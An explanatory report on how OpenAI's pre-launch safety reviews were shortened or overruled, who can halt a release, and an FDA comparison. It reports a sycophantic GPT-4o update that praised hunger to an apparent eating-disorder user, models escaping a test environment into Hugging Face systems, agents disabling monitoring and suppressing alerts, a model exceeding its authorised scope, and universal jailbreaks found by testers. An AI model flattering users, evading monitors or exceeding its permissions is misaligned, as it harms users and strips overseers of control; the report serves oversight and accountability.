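OpenAI overruled a warning in April 2025, as it later acknowledged in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one example, reported by Bloomberg and cited in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

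The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally did well on automatic tests of ability and behaviour. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide. None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

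OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model, which it called "vibe checks". Some of them said the updated model "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI chose the numbers over their impressions and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said the decision was "the wrong call".

The decision probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, since "slightly off" is a weak warning and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very little. But OpenAI had less reason to trust users' approval than it seems to have realised. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, and the same kind of ratings were among the measures OpenAI used in A/B tests. A model that has learned to please users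 will tend to do well in tests of whether users are pleased, and only the experts were assessing anything else.

A deadline doesn't explain the decision either. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so it hadn't invited people to a launch or chosen a date to beat Google. Waiting another week would have harmed the company very little.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI found and reversed the mistake within a week, but by then a very large number of people had used the update.

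OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an extra trial with volunteers. These changes are sensible, but they don't give the expert testers a veto, and the same executives could still decide that an impression wasn't strong enough to block a launch.

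### System cards that came late or not at all

OpenAI made deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, available to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February 2025. It published the system card on 25 February, as it was extending the tool to more users. In the card, OpenAI said it had completed its safety tests and governance reviews before the first launch. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and so would not get a separate card.

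OpenAI may have finished its tests on time even when it published the system card late. This is presumably what happened with much of the GPT-4o card, which came out twelve weeks after launch. During those weeks, people were already using the product, but nobody outside the company could check the tests or point out gaps in them.

The reason for leaving GPT-4.1 out has some merit, since writing a full report for a model that isn't the company's most capable may be a poor use of testers' time. But OpenAI decides which launches are important enough. In its account of the sycophancy update, published less than three weeks after GPT-4.1, OpenAI said that it wrote system cards for "big new launches" and also listed as a lesson that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

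Other companies have had similar disputes. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked Google about new risk tests for an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. Google first said that tests of the older Gemini 3 Pro applied, then said it had also run additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and the group concluded that users had probably had access to an unannounced model for seven days, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

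### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed rule

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the release broke OpenAI's own safety framework, which required safeguards against misalignment for such models, meant to protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework may also have been legally binding, because California's SB 53 has required large AI companies since January 2026 to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

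OpenAI denied any breach and said it was confident it had complied with the law. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and its spokesperson said internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

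The system card contains some of the best evidence against this defence. OpenAI admitted in it that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It had monitored the model's use inside the company only after the fact, and accepted that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. The card also says that in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That isn't proof of long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it makes the claim of "no evidence" seem slightly overstated.

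Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This objection is stronger because it holds whichever reading is right. A company that settles on a reading of its rule only when the rule would obstruct a release will have trouble persuading anyone that it would have read the rule the same way a year earlier.

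The dispute resembles the one about GPT-4 Turbo, in which Sam Altman allegedly told a colleague that the lawyers had said a review wasn't needed. In both cases, people disagreed about whether a rule applied, and those who wanted to launch decided. But in 2026 OpenAI published its reasoning, so outsiders could at least dispute it. California's attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and Gallagher points out that no independent body settles such questions before a model is released.

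If the critics are right, a safeguard was missing. This comes close to a bypass of safety review but isn't quite one, because the SAG did review the model.

OpenAI also went ahead with the launch after testers got past another of the model's safeguards, an automatic monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on a range of forbidden requests, and found six complete ones. OpenAI judged these "not blocking" and said it would fix them later. The decision was defensible because the monitor was one of several layers and the company could still suspend abusive accounts. However, the testers had worked with earlier models, the last of them GPT-5.2-Codex, so the problem of testing something other than the finished product remained.

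The argument about autonomy returned in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its later models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean…* that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI told Nolan it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, but didn't answer specific questions about whether the models had reached its "critical" level. The incident is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, but it does suggest that the safeguard was worth having.

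### The emails about monitoring

In the autumn of 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that, months before the models broke out, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the full text, which DT Next carried under the same title, the executives answered that testing needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the company added no further security measures.

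The reporters saw messages, so this is stronger evidence than the recollections behind most of the GPT-4o story. The executives' answer is the clearest known statement that a release date took priority over a safety concern. But the account of what happened after the emails comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. The article doesn't show that their warning was about the same tests that later went wrong, or that better monitoring would have stopped the models.

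OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In the published text, he doesn't dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer.

Critics of GPT-4o's week of testing in 2024 feared that hurried tests would miss a problem before the public got the model. By 2026 a model could do damage during the tests, before anyone had decided whether to release it, so a review just before launch would have come too late.

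Reuters reported in November that OpenAI employees had been warning leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. The warnings were mostly about spies and thieves rather than the review of new models, so they shouldn't count as another case of a shortened review.

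### What kind of failure was each?

| Case | Kind | OpenAI's position | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and other models, 2025: days for testing | Compression | Automation makes testing faster | Mostly anonymous, though METR confirms a short evaluation of o3 |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Overruled warning | It was the wrong decision | The only detailed account is OpenAI's own |
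| Deep research, February 2025 | Late disclosure | It finished the tests before launch | Outsiders can't check when the tests took place |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model | A missing card doesn't show missing tests |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Alleged breach, close to a bypass | The rule did not apply | It depends on how one reads the framework |
| Emails about monitoring, 2026 | Overruled warning | It takes concerns seriously and is strengthening security | The link to the later incidents is unproven |

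If the *Financial Times*' sources are right, the GPT-4o week was therefore probably not a one-off. In the later cases, OpenAI mostly did hold its reviews, and the complaints are about how long they lasted, what they covered and whether anyone acted on them. None of these cases is a clear bypass like the one Microsoft allegedly committed in India.

These cases aren't enough to tell how often reviews are shortened or overridden, because they became public through complaints from testers, a watchdog group or large numbers of annoyed users. Launches whose testers had all the time they wanted don't make the news, and neither do launches whose testers were unhappy but kept quiet. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, presumably including the one that made it flatter users, and it has described testers' doubts only about that one. Testers may have had no doubts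 about the other four, or they may have had doubts that turned out to be wrong.

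## Who can stop a launch now?

At most of the launches described so far, OpenAI's executives decided whether a tester's doubt justified a delay. They still decide first, but a committee of directors can now overrule them and halt a release, under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and two state attorneys general. By May 2026, the committee had formally asked for a delay twice.

### OpenAI's own framework

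In early September 2026 OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitor the company's restructuring. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges which threats are realistic, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The SAG then makes a recommendation, which is still advisory because OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it.

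Under the framework's firmest rule, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing any model that reaches the "critical" level. The framework doesn't list the safeguards that would make such a model acceptable, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It then said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a wider tightening of its standards and said the changes weren't solely a response to July's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

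Not For Private Gain objected to OpenAI planning Astra's release before updating its framework to explain what safeguards a critical model needs. By early September, OpenAI had classed Astra as critical and was planning to release it "soon". OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by then it was 17 months old.

OpenAI can reasonably say that detailed safeguards are hard to write for an ability no model has yet shown, but it had known since 2023 that it would eventually need them. If a company writes the standard while preparing the launch, it will be tempted to write one the model can meet, and outsiders will have no earlier version to compare it with.

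There is also a dispute about who carries out the tests. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the team remains. The SAG relies on test results, so a weaker team would weaken its review even if the rules stayed the same.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 as an advisory body, and it spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety practices. On 16 September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. By February 2025, OpenAI said the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

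At that point the authority came from the directors' own resolution, which they could presumably have withdrawn. The restructuring of October 2025 made this harder. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. Because California and Delaware supervise charities, both states' attorneys general reviewed the plan, and each set conditions for not objecting to it.

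OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. The memorandum keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a committee of the nonprofit and bars its chair from the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The PBC must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The SSC can also require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model's risk ratings would allow the release. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

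Delaware obtained nearly the same terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The power to halt a release that the ratings would permit is probably the most useful of these terms. In May 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium", which allowed the launch, and a reviewer whose only objection was that a week of testing was too short had no rule to cite. The SSC could now hold back a model because its tests were rushed, without citing a rule or showing that the model was dangerous.

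It is less clear whether a launch can go ahead if the SSC does nothing. The launch would be blocked if it needs the committee's approval, but if the committee only has the power to halt launches, it would proceed unless members object in time. The memorandum contains language supporting both readings, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract that should settle the question. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security matter.

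Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that his four-person panel was "not just talking about existential concerns" but about the whole range of safety and security issues. The article's examples include a chatbot so badly designed that it hurts people's mental health. OpenAI's tests under the Preparedness Framework before the launch of GPT-4o did not cover that danger.

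The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

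Kolter testified under oath and knew his committee's work firsthand, but he also had some reason to make the committee sound effective. The quoted testimony doesn't include which models were delayed, why, or for how long. The company agreed to both requests, so it is not yet known what would happen if it refused one.

### What the committee knows

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sit on the PBC's board. The advocacy groups found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The PBC must supply people and resources at no charge when the nonprofit reasonably asks for them, but outsiders can't tell whether the SSC has asked.

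Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which it makes sense for the company to do itself. But "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose most important remaining power is to overrule the company on safety.

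Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in October 2025, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory". He said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony is now some evidence that it has, although two requests that met no resistance don't prove much about control.

Kolter is better informed than Helen Toner was in 2022, when the directors depended heavily on Sam Altman for information about safety approvals. He can attend all the PBC's board and committee meetings, and he must receive whatever safety information the PBC's directors receive. But if executives don't tell those directors about an unapproved test, Kolter won't learn about it through these channels.

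The SSC has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it could have intervened before the Hugging Face attack if it had known about the problems in the preceding weeks. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming the cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these problems before the attack. OpenAI has since said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

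The attorneys general also required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one by early September. The two directors it had recently added, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

### Microsoft

Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake in the PBC under the 2025 restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The stake doesn't let Microsoft choose the PBC's directors, since only the nonprofit can appoint them.

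The SSC doesn't have much power over Microsoft either. Its authority covers OpenAI and the affiliates OpenAI controls, which don't include Microsoft. If Microsoft tested an OpenAI model on users in India today, the committee probably couldn't order it to stop. The committee could perhaps tell OpenAI not to supply the model, but that wouldn't have helped in 2022, when Microsoft already had GPT-4.

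The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was supposed to fill this gap because it covered launches by both companies. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's statement mentions the DSB, so the two companies could presumably change or abolish it without telling either state.

Under the February 2025 version of Microsoft's frontier framework, senior executives make the final decision on whether to deploy a high-risk model.

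### The launches that were held back

The US government delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, apparently only by asking. Altman told staff that OpenAI would first give the model to a small group of partners at the federal government's request, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

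For those weeks, the government had more control over individual customers than the SAG has ever had. The Information described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release, which suggests companies didn't know what rules applied. Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. He may have been right, but a company in that position is not entirely free to refuse.

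The finding behind the request is vague, described in The Information's headline as "security concerns". In April, Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. GPT-5.6 was later among the models involved in the Hugging Face attack (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The attack makes the government's caution look sensible, although a staggered release would not have prevented it because it came from OpenAI's own tests.

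OpenAI made the next decision itself, pausing all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

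Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release, so the government evidently didn't order the delay. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, OpenAI wrote that "we" could not rule out the critical level. The statement doesn't show whether the SAG or the SSC pressed for the delay or the executives acted on the test results on their own.

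On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it was preparing to deploy. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company's largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

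With GPT-4o, by contrast, the launch date was reportedly fixed and testing had to fit the time available. This delay is good evidence that OpenAI's executives will postpone a launch for some findings, even when doing so is costly. But the finding was unusually alarming, and it came a few weeks after the company's models had attacked another business. A doubt about persuasion scores might not have led to a delay.

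The pause was also fairly short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI restricted what most people could do with the model but did not withhold it. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get access to its full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

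It is hard to say whether this followed OpenAI's rules, because the framework didn't specify what safeguards were sufficient at the critical level. Outsiders therefore had no standard by which to judge the decision. If the restrictions work, most customers never get the dangerous ability, and the launch may be no riskier than that of a weaker model. But refusals can fail, and testers had found several ways around the cyber safeguards on earlier OpenAI models.

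Later in September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised in internal tests. If the report is accurate, this is a stronger case than GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned public release over a test result. Reuters described it as the company's decision, which could mean that executives chose it or that they accepted a reviewer's demand.

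### What the law allows

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), in force since January 2026, doesn't require anyone's approval before a launch. If a large developer breaks its published safety framework, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A hurried review therefore breaks this part of the law only if the company promised a better one in its framework.

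This gives companies a reason to promise less. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of several laws. This framework is now the company's official one under SB 53.

Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The groups point out that the new document omits the commitment to stop development at the critical level and the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. Outside testing has become optional, since OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from others.

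If the groups have read the two documents correctly, OpenAI could now launch a model without consulting the SAG, and doing so would probably not breach SB 53. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could argue that breaking the Preparedness Framework meant breaking the law. That argument would be considerably weaker today.

When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The SAG's role is now one of these voluntary promises. A company can properly keep such promises separate from its legal duties, and one that faced penalties for every ambitious promise would soon stop making them.

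New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state could not have used it against any of the launches discussed here.

The European Union has stronger powers. OpenAI's new framework also serves as the public summary of its safety plans under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, and it can remove them only from the European market.

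Officials can also demand that a company stop. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe. They also called for OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employee whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter does not have the force of a court order, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue.

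### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, filing a 31-page complaint in the Superior Court in San Francisco, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The defendants are the nonprofit (now called the OpenAI Foundation), the PBC, and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

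California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

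The complaint focuses on the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. The emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring could support this claim, if the state can show that the warnings concerned the same tests.

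Bonta also said that the attack was only one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

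According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, Bonta also cited OpenAI's October statement that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. He accused the company of hiding the extent of its violations. His office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

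Much of the state's evidence seems to come from OpenAI's own disclosures. This makes it fairly reliable, because companies rarely exaggerate their own failures. But other laboratories may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Engadget reported that OpenAI would have to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also wants the defendants to return money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, and each pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

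The penalties might be tiny compared with the nonprofit's stake in the PBC, which was worth close to $200 billion. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every person who relied on a misleading statement. The surrender of profits could cost much more. The court order would probably matter most for safety, because it would make some of OpenAI's voluntary precautions legally required.

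Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum that Bonta's office negotiated in 2025. Bonta might have used it, since the PBC's directors promised to consider only the mission in safety decisions, but he would have had to prove what they were thinking. It is probably easier to show that the company's public statements were untrue or that its test environment was insecure.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office.

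Pusateri has a point about other companies. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though the groups consider OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But similar accidents at competitors do little to rebut the claim that OpenAI's was foreseeable, because a problem that every laboratory has identified is, if anything, easier to foresee.

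The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. In the week of the filing, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Even if the state won completely, the outcome would probably regulate how OpenAI tests its models, and would not necessarily give anyone the power to block a launch.

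### Powers and their known uses

| Body | Power over a launch | Trigger | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides first, after the SAG's advice | Any launch under the Preparedness Framework | Slowed Astra in August 2026 and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, though reviewers may have pressed for either decision |
| SAG | Recommends | Results of the company's risk tests | Recommended GPT-4o's ratings in 2024 |
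| SSC | Can require safeguards or halt a release | A safety or security concern, even if the ratings permit release | Two formal requests for delay by May 2026, for models not identified |
| DSB | Approves launches by either company, by OpenAI's 2023 description | A model above an agreed capability threshold | Reviewed GPT-4 |
| US government | Asked for a staggered release and approved customers | Security concerns | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
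| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Can seek penalties afterwards | A breach of the company's published framework | Would not say whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex |
| California's courts | Can order changes to testing and award penalties | A successful lawsuit | Case filed on 16 November 2026, no ruling |
| European Commission | Can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it | A breach of the EU AI Act or a serious systemic risk | Power to fine began in August 2026 |
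| New York State | Powers under the RAISE Act | A breach of the Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

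## What does drug regulation show about deadlines and advisory votes?

The known cases at OpenAI and Microsoft are too few to show how deadlines usually affect safety reviews, or how often decision-makers ignore reviewers who can only advise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale, has faced both problems for decades, and its decisions are public, so researchers can count them.

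### The review clock

For about twenty years before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines, counted from the day a company submits its application. The FDA has six months to review "priority" drugs, which treat a disease with no satisfactory alternative or clearly improve on existing drugs. For most other drugs, the deadline was twelve months at first and has been ten since 1997.

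The FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs by deadline, but no law requires it to, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Missing too many deadlines could still cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

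Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published an earlier study of these deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs that got more time. FDA officials challenged the finding. The 2012 study covered a longer period and looked separately at when the FDA approved drugs and what happened to them afterwards.

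There is strong evidence that deadlines affect when drugs are approved. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a still-unapproved drug in each month of its review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadline existed, approval was, if anything, less likely than usual in the sixth month.

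Congress also created something close to an experiment when it changed the twelve-month deadline for standard drugs. Approvals had bunched in the twelfth month, but after 1997 the peak moved to the tenth. It is hard to think of a cause other than the change in deadline.

### Safety problems after approval

The second part of the study covered 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. It compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, adjusting for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's previous approvals.

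The approximate 95 per cent intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors. A black-box warning is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Drugs studied | Approvals just before a deadline, compared with others | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 337 | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 337 | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
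| Some dosage form discontinued | 337 | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Safety alerts | 247 | About 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |

The intervals are very wide. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn for safety reasons, the central estimate for drugs approved just before the deadline would be about 12 per cent, with an interval from 3 to 40 per cent. The result for discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

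Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside experts. A 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general found staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. The complaint about GPT-4o's week of testing is similar in one respect, because the Preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to analyse the results.

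### The dispute over the data

Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, who were among the critics of the 2008 study, also criticized the later one in *Time Enough for Safety*, a paper written with Andreas Schick. They argued that the study left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained "several clear errors". According to the paper's abstract, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant" after they corrected the data and added the variables.

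This objection is serious because withdrawals are rare enough that correcting a few entries could change the result substantially. Confounding is also plausible. Reviewers may argue about a drug's worrying side effect until the deadline is close, and the drug may then have problems on the market because of that side effect rather than a rushed review.

But the hardest cases presumably also tend to miss the deadline, which puts them in the comparison group and should make it look worse. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis on drugs matched by their characteristics, and none of their checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. They also acknowledged that deadlines may do more good than harm overall, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

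The deadlines almost certainly changed the timing of the FDA's drug approvals. They probably also made some approvals worse, though a reader who trusts the critics' version of the data could reasonably doubt that.

### Deadlines that nobody imposed

OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date itself, apparently to get ahead of Google. Because the date was not a legal deadline, a study of informal deadlines may be a better comparison.

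In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.64 per cent of all drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month. They knew of no formal end-of-year target at any of these regulators, and the FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September.

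The most convincing evidence is that drug approvals jump before local holidays. They jump in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving but not elsewhere, and in Asian countries before the Lunar New Year but not in the United States or Europe. Regulators seem to want to finish pending work before a break.

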